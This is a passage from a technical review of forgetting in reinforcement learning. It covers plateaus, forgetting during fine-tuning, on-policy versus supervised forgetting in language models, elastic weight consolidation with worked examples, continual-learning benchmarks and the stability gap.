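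Nikishin and colleagues also found a plateau that neither interference nor loss of plasticity seems to explain. In Assault, their agent stalled at around 2,800 points, and giving it new weights did not help. At about that score, enemies begin to appear from the sides as well as from above, so the agent has to start shooting left and right, which had been useless until then. Nikishin and colleagues attribute the plateau to exploration. A copy of the agent that started every episode just before this change would get many more chances to discover the sideways shots, so its score might rise even without interference.

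A more recent explanation is that each policy update is too large. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, studied PPO, which repeatedly collects a batch of experience and updates the policy on it. Each batch gives only a noisy estimate of which changes would help, so if the policy changes too much in response, it keeps overshooting and never settles on a good solution.

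They tested this on a walking task with 512 different simulated robot bodies. A stalled policy began improving at once when they kept it closer to its own recent versions, which makes each change smaller. Loosening this constraint in a well-trained agent brought its performance down to the lower plateau. Since the stalled network could learn again without new weights or a new starting point, neither lasting damage to the network nor a shortage of useful data had caused the stall. In Kinetix, a more varied set of simulated physics tasks, performance under standard settings levelled off within ten billion steps. With over a million copies of the environment running in parallel, it kept rising for up to a trillion.

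These results concern PPO, which discards each batch after using it, and they may not carry over to agents like Rainbow that reuse old experience. They also don't rule out interference. The score in the walking task is an average over the 512 bodies, so it could stay flat while large updates made some bodies walk better and others worse.

Randomness in the environment is another possible cause. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added noise to the observations and actions in three simulated control tasks. In the hardest settings, the main failure was unstable value learning rather than a gradual loss of plasticity. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) traces loss of plasticity to the training objective, which changes with every round of learning, so even an agent in an unchanging environment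 faces a series of new tasks.

The cause is hard to identify partly because researchers often infer it from the agent's score. *AltNet* (2025) uses performance as a stand-in for plasticity because nobody has identified the underlying cause of plasticity loss. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that how randomly a PPO agent acts strongly affects how much plasticity it loses, which makes it even harder to separate exploration problems from network problems.

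### Two ways to score 6,600

A small calculation shows why the score from the start can't settle the question. Suppose that finishing the early part of a game earns 6,600 points and that failing earlier earns nothing. If an agent finishes the early part with probability p and then earns v more points on average, its average score is

p × (6,600 + v).

An agent that always finishes the early part but scores no points afterwards has p = 1 and v = 0, and scores 6,600. An agent that has learned to score another 4,400 points in the later part, but now finishes the early part only 60% of the time, scores 0.6 × (6,600 + 4,400) = 6,600. Deployed evaluation gives both the same result, although the second agent has learned the later part and lost some of its skill in the earlier one.

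Testing from a saved late state as well would measure v separately and distinguish these two agents, but it would not explain why an agent has v = 0. That agent may have had too little practice in the later part, or it may be unable to learn that part without damaging its early play. To find out which, an experimenter could train the original network from the late state and keep testing it from the ordinary start. If v rose while p stayed near 1, the agent had mainly lacked practice. If p fell as v rose, the later learning was damaging the earlier skill. The Memento experiment can't show such a fall because only the copy trains on the later part.

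## Fine-tuned agents that lose skills far from the start

The agent in the Memento experiment had to discover the later part of its game for itself, but an agent can also bring a late-game skill from earlier training. In fine-tuning, experimenters take a trained network and train it further on a new task, hoping that its old skills will save time. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) found in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* that these skills often disappear before the agent gets to use them. Every episode begins at the start of the new task, so the agent trains on the early part first, and those updates damage what it knew about the later part.

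Most research on forgetting tests whether an agent can still do its old tasks, but Wołczyk and colleagues score agents only on the new task. Forgetting still matters there because the new task requires the old skill.

### CLOSE and FAR states

They divide the states of the new task into two sets, CLOSE and FAR. The agent can easily reach CLOSE states from the starting state, so it visits them often from the first episode onward. It can reach FAR states only by passing through CLOSE ones. In a video game, CLOSE might be the first level and FAR all the later levels.

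In a *state coverage gap*, the pre-trained agent does well on FAR but doesn't know how to behave on CLOSE. For example, a robot may know how to pick up and place objects but not how to open a drawer, and its new task may require it to open the drawer first. While it learns to do that, it doesn't practice moving objects, and each update can change weights that both skills share.

In an *imperfect cloning gap*, the pre-trained agent is a slightly flawed copy of an agent that does well everywhere. Small flaws compound over a long episode. Suppose crossing CLOSE takes 300 steps and an episode ends only when the agent makes a fatal mistake. An expert that makes a fatal mistake on 0.1% of its steps gets across in 74% of episodes, while a copy that makes one on 1% of its steps gets across in only 5%. If these error rates stay the same beyond CLOSE, FAR accounts for 74% of the expert's steps but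 only 5% of the copy's. Fine-tuning then mostly corrects the copy's behaviour on CLOSE, and its decent behaviour on FAR can get worse.

Wołczyk and colleagues also built a task small enough to work through by hand. An agent must walk right from home to an apple M steps away and then walk back. It observes the number −c on the way out and c on the way back. It steps right with probability σ(w·o + b), where o is the observation, w and b are the only two weights, and σ converts any number into a probability. Its initial weights were trained only on the way back.

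Each update on the way out changes w and b in the proportion −c to 1. For every 1 + c² that the update adds to w·o + b on the way out, it adds 1 − c² on the way back, where the sum should stay negative. Suppose c is 0.5 and pre-training started with both weights at zero and ended with the agent correctly stepping left 95% of the time on the way back. When fine-tuning starts, the agent steps right only 15% of the time on the way out. Training it there until it steps right 95% of the time lowers its accuracy on the way back to 53%. If c were 1, the updates would not affect its behavior on the way back. In the experiments, forgetting was worse for small c and for distant apples, which the agent seldom reached early in training.

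### Three agents with something to lose

The main experiments used two games and a simulated robot arm.

| Task | What the agent already knew | CLOSE | FAR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetHack | An imitation of an expert program | First dungeon level | Later levels | Imperfect cloning |
| Montezuma's Revenge | The game from Room 7 onward | Rooms before Room 7 | Room 7 and later rooms | State coverage |
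| Four-stage robot task | The last two stages | Hammering in a nail, pushing an object | Pulling a bolt out of a wall, pushing an object around a wall | State coverage |

NetHack generates new dungeon levels for every game, so an agent must learn general skills instead of a fixed route. The pre-trained network had learned to imitate AutoAscend, a rule-based program, from 115 billion recorded steps. It averaged about 5,200 points but rarely left the first level, although AutoAscend regularly went deeper. In the robot task, the agent must complete all four stages in one episode, with up to 200 steps for each. It had already reached a 100% success rate on the last two stages.

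The NetHack agent lost its advantage after ordinary fine-tuning. Its final average score was lower than that of a network trained from scratch, and the agent almost never left the first level.

| NetHack agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Pre-trained, before fine-tuning | 5,218 |
| Trained from scratch | 776 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 647 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 3,976 |
| Fine-tuning with behavioural cloning | 7,610 |
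| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 |

The last three agents each used a method to limit forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that were important for earlier learning. Behavioural cloning and kickstarting penalise changes in the agent's behaviour. Kickstarting raised the score above 10,000, about double the previous best for a neural network in this setting.

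Forgetting may not explain the whole difference. Wołczyk and colleagues switched off the entropy bonus, a small reward for acting randomly, whenever they used a protective method. The ordinary fine-tuned agent kept the bonus, which could have pushed it away from the behaviour it had copied. Running ordinary fine-tuning without the bonus would separate the two effects.

### Tests that begin in FAR states

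Wołczyk and colleagues began some test episodes in FAR states to measure the later skills separately. For NetHack, they had AutoAscend play until it reached a chosen level, then saved the game. They collected 200 saves for level 4 and 200 for Sokoban, a side branch where the player solves box-pushing puzzles. Every 25 million training steps, they had the agent continue from each save.

On level 4, the ordinary fine-tuned agent soon earned much less than the pre-trained one had. EWC helped for a while, and behavioural cloning and kickstarting improved the score throughout. In Sokoban, behavioural cloning preserved the skill better than kickstarting did. Tests from the usual start could not have shown this, because the agents so rarely reached Sokoban that the one with behavioural cloning scored 0.00 there and the one with kickstarting 0.04.

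Sokoban is a less clear case of interference than level 4. Solving its puzzles brings no immediate points, so an agent may drop the skill in favour of behaviour that earns points sooner. The skill would still be useful later, since completing the branch gives the player valuable equipment.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent's success rate in Room 7 fell soon after ordinary fine-tuning began. It started to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent was reaching the room on its own, but never returned to its original level. The success rate of an agent fine-tuned with behavioural cloning stayed stable. The two agents' scores from the ordinary start did not begin to separate until about 20 million steps. Before then, those scores alone would not have revealed that only one agent was losing its skill in Room 7.

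The robot lost its skills even faster. In one test, its success rate at pushing an object around a wall fell to zero after 100,000 steps, although the policy still gave high probability to some of the correct actions. The robot later relearned the stage with a noticeably different policy. On the four-stage task, ordinary fine-tuning gave almost the same results as training from scratch, while behavioural cloning solved all four stages 80% of the time.

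### Behavioural cloning and kickstarting

Both methods keep a frozen copy of the pre-trained policy, π\*, and compare the current policy, π, with it. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL(π\* ‖ π) = Σ π\*(a|s) × log[π\*(a|s) / π(a|s)], summed over the actions a.

This is zero when the two policies choose each action in state s with the same probability, and grows as they diverge. The program adds one of two penalties to the usual training objective:

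behavioural cloning penalty = average of KL(π\* ‖ π) over stored states from pre-training,

kickstarting penalty = average of KL(π\* ‖ π) over states that the current policy visits.

In a state coverage gap, the stored states come from FAR, so behavioural cloning rehearses the old skill while leaving the agent free to learn on CLOSE. Kickstarting fails completely in this setting because the agent at first visits only CLOSE, where the penalty makes it imitate a policy that hasn't learned how to act in those states.

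In NetHack, the frozen policy plays reasonably well on the first level too, so imitating it there does little harm and keeps the agent good enough to go deeper. As the agent reaches more levels, the kickstarting penalty covers those as well. Wołczyk and colleagues shrank the penalty by 0.002% at each update, which halves it about every 35,000 updates and lets the agent gradually improve on its teacher. Kickstarting can't rehearse places the agent doesn't visit, which is a weakness in Sokoban. The researchers used AutoAscend's recorded games, which include Sokoban, for behavioural cloning in NetHack.

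The store of old states can be small. On the robot task, 100 samples were enough to preserve good performance, though the old skills dipped further at the beginning. Choosing the samples can be harder because, as Wołczyk and colleagues note, it may not be obvious where an old policy deserves protection, and protecting a poor policy stops the agent from improving. Their experiments also had a clear boundary between old and new learning, because the researchers themselves switched the agent from pre-training to fine-tuning.

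### How resets contribute to the forgetting

Forgetting depended on where the robot started. When the stages were reordered so that the two familiar ones came first, there was no forgetting, and ordinary fine-tuning did as well as the protective methods or slightly better. Each reset returned the robot to a stage it knew, so it kept practising its old skills while it learned the new ones.

With the familiar stages last, adding more unfamiliar stages before them reduced the benefit of pre-training. Wołczyk and colleagues measured this benefit as

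(S − S₀) / (1 − S₀),

where S is the average success rate over the whole of fine-tuning and S₀ is the same average for an agent trained from scratch. A value of 0 means that pre-training gave no advantage. For the bolt-pulling stage, the benefit under ordinary fine-tuning was 0.28 with one unfamiliar stage before the familiar ones and 0.03 with four. The figure for one stage is imprecise, with a 90% interval from 0.01 to 0.46. Behavioural cloning scored 0.92 and 0.94.

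A robot that can't hammer in the nail uses up its 200 steps and starts the next episode back at the nail. After 500 such episodes, its replay buffer of 100,000 steps contains only hammering. One of the protective methods reserved a tenth of this buffer for old experience and did better than EWC on this task, which suggests that lack of practice was a large part of the problem.

A robot that can't hammer would get stuck at the nail even without resets, so resets are not the only cause. They do more harm when the agent sometimes gets through CLOSE, because each reset cuts short its practice on FAR and makes it cross CLOSE again. In the gridworld with no way back to the start, frequent resets prevented forgetting by returning the agent to the one state it could not otherwise revisit. Here they give the agent more practice on the early states and less on the later ones. They also keep tests that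 begin at the start from detecting the loss.

### Fresh episodes in language-model training

Fine-tuning a language model with reinforcement learning also consists of episodes. The prompt is the starting state, and each token the model writes, a word or part of a word, is an action. The reward usually comes at the end of the answer, and then a new prompt starts the next episode. During fine-tuning, the start-state distribution consists of prompts for the new task. Prompts for older tasks are even less accessible than FAR states, because no answer to a new prompt leads to them. Training rewards therefore can't show whether the model has gotten worse at the old tasks, but an experimenter can easily test this by giving it old prompts at any time.

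The usual alternative is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce supplied answers. Several papers from 2025 found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare the methods at equal skill on the new task. Scores on unrelated tests hardly changed with reinforcement learning. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning reached similar skill only by losing older abilities, especially in mathematics.

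Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference in *Retaining by Doing*. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a general-knowledge test, supervised training raised its accuracy on that test by 11.1 percentage points but lowered its average on other tests by 38.5. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt, raised accuracy by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tests. When they trained the model on instruction following, GRPO gained less than supervised training (18.4 points against 25.2) but also lost less on other tests (3.4 against 27.8).

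Both groups attribute the difference to on-policy data, meaning answers the current model generates. Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and both A and B are correct. If training removes C and keeps the ratio of A to B, their probabilities become 0.83 and 0.17, and the KL of the new policy from the old one is 0.51. If the supplied answer is always B, supervised training pushes B's probability towards 1 and the KL towards 2.30. Both policies end up giving only correct answers, but the supervised one moves much further from the original. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards finds the correct policy with the smallest KL from the original.

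They also found that the KL divergence from the original model to the fine-tuned one, measured on the new task's prompts, predicts how much a model forgets. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models. In the small experiment, they could calculate which correct labels required the least change from the original model. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that rewards themselves don't protect old abilities.

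Chen and colleagues tested the role of on-policy data more directly. Removing GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model had little effect on forgetting, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. Models also forgot little when trained with an older reinforcement learning algorithm that lacks GRPO's comparison between answers. Supervised training caused less forgetting when the model generated fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data, but not when all the answers came from the original model. Unlike Shenfeld and colleagues, they found that KL divergence from the original model did not always track forgetting.

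The NetHack agent also learned from on-policy data, generated by its own actions, but its score still fell from 5,218 points to 647. This is compatible with the language model results, because learning from its own answers can keep a model close to its old behaviour on the new prompts but gives it no practice on the old ones. How much it forgets still depends on how much the updates change its behaviour in situations missing from its training. The language models in these papers may also have forgotten less because each learned only one new task and the tests mostly covered abilities from their original training.

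### A benchmark where reinforcement learning forgets

In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (July 2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues challenged the idea that reinforcement learning naturally resists forgetting. They argue that earlier tests understated forgetting. One 2025 comparison, by Lai and colleagues, used datasets published two to seven years before the model it tested, so the model's training data might already have included similar material. Another based its conclusions on a single jigsaw task.

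For their own benchmark, Luo and colleagues train vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on five tasks in a row: medical images, navigation, geometry, visual puzzles and financial charts. All five datasets date from May to October 2025. Luo and colleagues chose tasks on which the model scored poorly before training, and checked that the correct answers were generally harder for it to predict than those in the benchmark used by Lai and colleagues. These checks make prior exposure less likely. Running the same training on both benchmarks would show more directly whether familiarity had hidden the forgetting.

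The results below are for a 4-billion-parameter model. The backward transfer figures can be calculated from the other two columns. GSPO is a newer algorithm related to GRPO, and CPO is the remedy Luo and colleagues propose.

| Training method | Average accuracy just after each task (%) | Average accuracy at the end (%) | Backward transfer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 62.8 | 40.3 | −28.1 |
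| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | −13.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | −8.2 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | −17.7 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | −3.0 |

Models trained with reinforcement learning therefore forgot a lot, but less than those trained with supervised learning. The comparison is not quite fair, because the supervised models learned to give bare answers while the reinforcement learning models wrote out their reasoning first. Accuracy on some tasks also fell much more than the averages show. With GSPO, navigation accuracy was 85.9% just after training on that task, 59.6% after geometry, 39.9% after the puzzles and 43.2% at the end.

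Navigation lost 26 points during the next task, so the length of the sequence can't explain all of the forgetting. The models also lost abilities they had before this training. On 11 scores from outside tests, the original model averaged 59.5, compared with 50.9 after GSPO and 44.9 after supervised training. The GSPO result contradicts a general claim that reinforcement learning leaves older abilities intact, but it doesn't overturn the 2025 results for one new task at a time.

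### Limiting drift on the wrong prompts

Luo and colleagues trace the problem to where the usual penalty measures drift. GRPO's optional penalty is

average of KL(π ‖ π_old) over prompts from the new task,

while forgetting depends on behaviour on old prompts. They prove that

loss on the old task ≤ B × √(H × D / 2),

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and D is the average KL(π_old ‖ π) per token on old prompts, measured along answers that the old policy would give. A small D therefore guarantees a small loss. The penalty on new prompts gives no such guarantee unless the new and old tasks are similar.

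The guarantee is weak for long answers. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 2,048 tokens, ensuring a loss of at most 0.1 requires a D of about 0.00001. A policy could drift much further without losing any accuracy, so the bound gives a safe region but doesn't predict how much a model will forget.

The two-weight model from the beginning, which predicts w1 + w2 for A and w2 for B, shows why the choice of prompts matters. If we limit the change in A's prediction, w2 can still fall as long as w1 rises to compensate, which leads to the solution that is right for both. Limiting the change in B's prediction instead protects A only by preventing the model from learning B.

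The experiments partly support this account. Luo and colleagues write that GRPO's penalty fails to reduce forgetting and makes new tasks harder to learn. But in the 4-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced the average loss from 13.6 to 8.2 points and improved final accuracy. In a 2-billion-parameter model, it reduced the loss from 14.5 to 8.1 points, but final accuracy fell from 44.3% to 42.3% because the model had learned less at first. The penalty seems to reduce both forgetting and learning, so it does not always improve final accuracy.

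Luo and colleagues also say that Shenfeld and colleagues partly credit this penalty for the low forgetting they observed, but Shenfeld and colleagues trained without it. They claim that on-policy learning tends to keep KL small by itself, and that KL on new prompts predicts forgetting across different ways of learning the same task. This can be true even if a penalty on new prompts protects poorly against forgetting across a sequence of different tasks.

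CPO is meant to limit drift on old tasks without storing their prompts. After each task, it adds the weights that moved most during training to a protected set, then penalises further movement of those weights during later tasks. The choice of weights matters, because protecting a random set of the same size barely helped, with a final accuracy of 56.2% compared with 67.3% for CPO. CPO also measurably reduced drift on old prompts. But it needs a signal when each task ends, because that is when it selects the weights to protect.

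## Elastic weight consolidation and the standard sequence of tasks

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which is older and more widely used than CPO, also needs a signal when each task ends. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu et al., 2016) introduced it for networks that learn several tasks in turn. Researchers usually test such methods on a fixed list of tasks, with known switches between tasks and ordinary resets within each task.

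### A separate penalty for each weight

A large network can usually solve task A with many different settings of its weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues reasoned that one of these settings probably also solves task B and lies close to the weights the network already has. EWC looks for it by tying each weight to its old value, as if with a spring, and using stiffer springs for the weights that matter most to A. While the network learns B, it minimises

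loss on B + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ\*)², summed over the weights i.

Here θᵢ is the current value of a weight, θᵢ\* is its anchor (its value at the end of task A), Fᵢ is its importance for A, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty.

The importances form the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. To estimate them, EWC runs examples from A through the network, takes the derivative of the output's log-probability with respect to each weight, and averages the squares of these derivatives. Near a minimum of A's loss, this average equals the loss's second derivative, so it measures how steeply the loss climbs as the weight moves away from its anchor. In Bayesian terms, A's data make some weight settings more probable than others, and EWC approximates that distribution with a bell curve centred on the anchors. Later training uses this curve in place of A's data.

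Suppose learning task A leaves two weights, u and v, at 1, with importances of 10 and 0.1. Task B's loss is ½(u + v − 3)², which is lowest when the weights add up to 3. The table compares three ways of training on B, with λ = 1. The equal penalty gives both weights the average importance of 5.05.

| Training on B | u | v | Increase in A's loss | Remaining loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.26 | 0 |
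| Equal penalty | 1.14 | 1.14 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| EWC | 1.01 | 1.90 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

With EWC, almost all of the change is in the unimportant weight. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw a similar contrast on handwritten digits whose pixels they scrambled differently for each task. With an equal penalty on every weight, the network could not change enough to learn the second task, while with EWC it learned the second task and retained the first.

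EWC uses only the diagonal of the matrix, so it measures the importance of each weight separately and ignores how a change in one weight can compensate for a change in another. In the two-weight model that predicts w1 + w2 for A and w2 for B, the weights (0.5, 0.5) give the correct prediction for A, and both weights have an importance of 1. Training on B with EWC and λ = 1 reduces w2 to 0.25 and leaves w1 at 0.5, so both predictions are wrong by 0.25. The full matrix would penalise only changes in w1 + w2, so training could raise w1 as w2 fell and reach (1, 0), which is correct for both tasks. But a full matrix has a row and a column for every weight, which makes it far too large for most networks.

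### Ten Atari games in one network

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested EWC with a version of DQN on sets of ten Atari games. They drew each set at random from 19 games that a separate DQN could learn to play at human level within 50 million frames. The agent trained on one game for a long block before moving to another. The games came in random order and could return several times. After each block, they tested the agent on all ten games without letting it learn from the tests.

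Each game's score ranged from 0, for random play, to 1, for human level or better, and the total was the sum of the ten scores. Under plain training the total stayed below 1, because the agent never learned more than one game at a time. With EWC the agent learned several, although its total remained below that of ten separate networks. The totals under plain training and EWC began to diverge when games that EWC was already protecting came back.

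The EWC agent also used mechanisms other than the penalty. A task-recognition model inferred the current game from the screen, using a separate statistical model of the pixels for each game. It added a new one whenever an untrained model fit the recent images best. The agent kept a separate replay buffer for each game it recognised. Each layer of the network also had biases and gains specific to each game, which shift and scale the signals passing through the shared weights. These did not change while the agent learned other games. Each of these mechanisms could reduce forgetting or speed up relearning, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the whole system than for the penalty alone.

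Telling the agent which game it was playing improved its score only modestly, so the recognition model seems to have worked well. Recognising the task may be easier in Atari, where games look very different, than in a world where the same scene can require different behaviour.

In another test, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a network trained on a single game. The network tolerated more noise when it was concentrated on weights with low estimated importance, which suggests that the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix is a useful guide to importance. But noise confined to weights with an estimated importance of zero did as much damage as noise that favoured unimportant weights, so EWC leaves some weights freer to change than it should.

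### Where the method needs a boundary

EWC sets its anchors when a task ends, so it needs a signal that the task has ended. The penalty is designed for a network that has reached a minimum of the loss, which is not the case in the middle of a task. Suppose a weight has to rise from 0 to 1 to solve task A, whose loss is ½(w − 1)², and the program sets an anchor when the weight has reached 0.4. With an importance of 1, further training on A moves the weight only to 0.7 if λ = 1 and to 0.46 if λ = 9, so the penalty prevents the agent from finishing the task it is meant to protect. Kirkpatrick and colleagues reduced this risk by protecting a game only after the agent had played it for 20 million frames.

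Estimating importance also requires examples from the right task. In the Atari experiment, the program drew 100 batches from the replay buffer at each switch. If the signal comes late and there is only one buffer, some of these examples belong to the next task. In the two-weight model, examples from B would give w1 an importance of 0, since B's prediction does not depend on it, and a weight that A needs would be left unprotected. The anchor would also be wrong, because training on B would already have moved w2.

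With more than two tasks, the method must combine several penalties. Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that these can be kept separate or merged, because the sum of two quadratic penalties is also quadratic. If a weight is equally important for two tasks and has anchors at 1 and 1.2, the merged anchor is 1.1. Some later versions add up the importances but keep only the latest anchor, which is 1.2 in this example. This saves memory, and the earlier anchor has already influenced the latest weights.

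Because the importances are summed, a thousand false boundaries during one long task would count that task's importance a thousand times and leave the network almost unable to change. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues, 2026) tested an online variant on simulated parking. This variant multiplies the old total by a decay factor at each boundary, which keeps the total from growing without limit. But with a factor of 0.5, ten boundaries reduce an old task's importance to about 0.1% of its original value, whether or not the task will return.

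Gradual change leaves no good moment for an anchor. Suppose the best value of a weight drifts from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, and the program sets a new anchor after each of the ten stages, adding an importance of 1 every time. With λ = 1, training in stage k minimises

½(w − tₖ)² + ½(k − 1)(w − wₖ₋₁)²,

where tₖ is the current best value and wₖ₋₁ is the result of the previous stage. The solution is the average of all the best values so far. The weight therefore ends at 0.55, although the current conditions call for 1.0. If the early conditions never return, the agent has sacrificed performance for nothing. If they do return, 0.55 is wrong for them too. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, accordingly describe task boundaries as privileged information, because they can tell a learner when to consolidate what it knows.

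### A fixed list of robot tasks

The usual test of EWC provides these boundaries. *Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark of ten simulated robot-arm tasks, such as hammering in a nail, closing a tap, placing an object on a shelf and unplugging a peg. Its main sequence runs through all ten twice in the same order.

The arm trains on each task for a million steps in 200-step episodes, with about 5,000 resets per task. Each reset puts the objects in new random positions. When the task changes, the program empties the replay buffer and switches to a new output head, a final layer reserved for one task. Every 20,000 steps, it tests the policy on all the tasks for ten episodes each. Each test uses that task's starting states and output head.

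Let pᵢ(t) be the success rate on task i at time t, Tᵢ the end of training on that task, and T the end of the whole sequence. The benchmark reports three averages over the tasks:

- Average performance is the mean of pᵢ(T).
- Forgetting is the mean of pᵢ(Tᵢ) − pᵢ(T), which is close to backward transfer with the sign reversed.
- Forward transfer uses the formula given earlier for the benefit of pre-training. It is negative if the agent learns new tasks more slowly than an agent starting from scratch.

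The results below are for the full sequence of 20 tasks. The second column shows the success rate just after training on each task, which is the sum of average performance and forgetting.

| Method | Success just after training | Average performance at the end | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Equal penalty on all weights | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.02 | −0.71 |
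| EWC | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| PackNet, which reserves weights for each task | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Replay of all past experience | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.07 | −1.34 |

The final score of 0.05 under plain training is what an agent would get by solving only the last of the 20 tasks. EWC prevented almost all of this forgetting, but the agent learned new tasks less well, so most of the tasks it failed at the end were ones it had never mastered. The agent that replayed everything forgot little mainly because it had learned so little.

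No method learned the tasks faster when the list was repeated. Average forward transfer fell in the second half for every method, from 0.32 to 0.08 under plain training. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest loss of plasticity as one possible cause. Their procedure may also contribute, since each task switch empties the buffer, which the agent at first refills with random actions. In separate tests where the agent learned the same task twice, keeping the buffer or exploring with the current policy improved transfer.

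Scores also depend on the version of the benchmark. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022) notes that a later version corrected problems in the original tasks' reward functions.

### Games and household tasks

*CORA* (Powers, Xing and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar protocol to Atari, two sets of games with randomly generated levels, and a simulated home. The Atari sequence has six games, with 50 million frames on each, and repeats five times. Training pauses at regular intervals for ten test episodes on every task. On CORA's measure of forgetting, where higher is worse, EWC reduced the Atari score from 5.6 to 0.7. It did not help on Procgen, one of the sets with generated levels, where the score was 2.5 with EWC and 2.2 without protection. Success on one sequence is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another.

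*COOM*, by Tomilin, Fang and colleagues, builds sequences of tasks from the first-person shooter Doom. Some sequences change only the appearance of the game and its objects, while others also change the goals, so an agent may have to hunt enemies in one task and hide from them in the next. Each task lasts 200,000 steps, after which the program empties the buffer. On the eight tasks with different goals, EWC reduced forgetting from 0.48 under plain training to 0.05 and raised average performance from 0.44 to 0.65. EWC again slowed new learning, with forward transfer of −0.38.

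The format is still in use. *CRoSS* (Denker, 2026) introduced further task sequences, partly modelled on Continual World, for simulated wheeled robots and a robot arm.

### What the standard scores can detect

With a fixed sequence of tasks, the experimenter knows when the agent had each skill and what it trained on afterwards, and can test every old skill directly. Reporting forgetting alongside forward transfer also exposes methods that preserve old tasks by not learning new ones.

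A low forgetting score is hard to interpret on its own. On a harder version of the Doom sequence, EWC's forgetting score was 0.00, but its average performance was only 0.07, so it had learned almost nothing that it could forget.

The scores are also a poor measure of forgetting within a task. As in the earlier experiments, resets let the agent relearn an early movement before the final test, and tests that begin at the start of the task can miss the loss of a later movement.

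Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark relies on task boundaries and cannot test gradual drift. The arm's observations contain only 12 numbers, which do not identify the task, so it depends on the program to select the right head. Wołczyk and colleagues also chose EWC's penalty strength by comparing final scores over the whole sequence. Meinert and colleagues object to this kind of tuning because it can use information that an agent with only one lifetime would not have.

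### The stability gap

A network may temporarily lose a skill while learning the next task, even if it has the skill again by the end. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) found this in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* by testing image-recognition networks after every update instead of only at the end of each task. Accuracy on old tasks fell sharply when a new task began and then partly recovered. They called this drop the stability gap.

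In one experiment, a network learned 20 image tasks while replaying a small store of old examples. Its average accuracy at the end was 32.9%. De Lange and colleagues also recorded the lowest accuracy on each earlier task at any time after the network had learned it. The average of these minima was 0.5% with a test after every update, and 3.6% with a test every 1,000 updates. The network had thus lost almost all of its accuracy on each earlier task at some point, and less frequent tests missed part of the loss.

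They explain the gap by comparing two influences on the weights, one from the new task and one that protects the old tasks. When the task switches, the network has usually just settled on a solution for the old tasks, so replayed examples produce almost no correction. With EWC, the penalty's gradient for a weight is λFᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ\*), which is exactly zero while the weight is at its anchor, so the penalty has no effect on the first update.

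The earlier example with weights u and v shows the effect. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step on B moves both weights from 1 to 1.1. The penalty starts to pull the important weight back only after this step, and that weight ends near 1.01. It is about 11 times as far from 1 after the first step as it is at the end.

*Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) found the gap even when a network could train on all the old data, which suggests that better replay alone would not remove it. The gap can also appear without a change of task. *Chunking* (2023) divided data from a single distribution into chunks, trained on one chunk at a time, and saw sudden drops at the start of new chunks in all but one of its tests.

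Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, showed the same effect in agents. They used two pole-balancing problems, each described by four numbers, and made three tasks from each by rotating or reflecting those numbers in different ways. The physics and rewards stayed the same, and the agent received a label identifying its current task. When a new task began, the agent also kept training on the old ones, with equal shares of experience from each task.

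The researchers tested the agents every 15 steps for the first 30,000 steps of each task, over 50 runs per algorithm. With all four algorithms, including DQN and SAC (the latter used in Continual World), performance on an old task dropped sharply after at least one switch, then recovered partly or fully. The drop still occurred when the researchers kept the replay buffers and the optimiser's internal state across the switch, so clearing them was not the cause.

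Pusch and colleagues also tested networks whose weights lay on the straight line between the solutions before and after a switch. For both versions of SAC, these networks did nearly as well on the first task as the solutions at either end, so a path without a large drop existed, but training did not follow it. For the DQN and DDPG algorithms, performance also fell along the straight line, so such a path may be harder to find.

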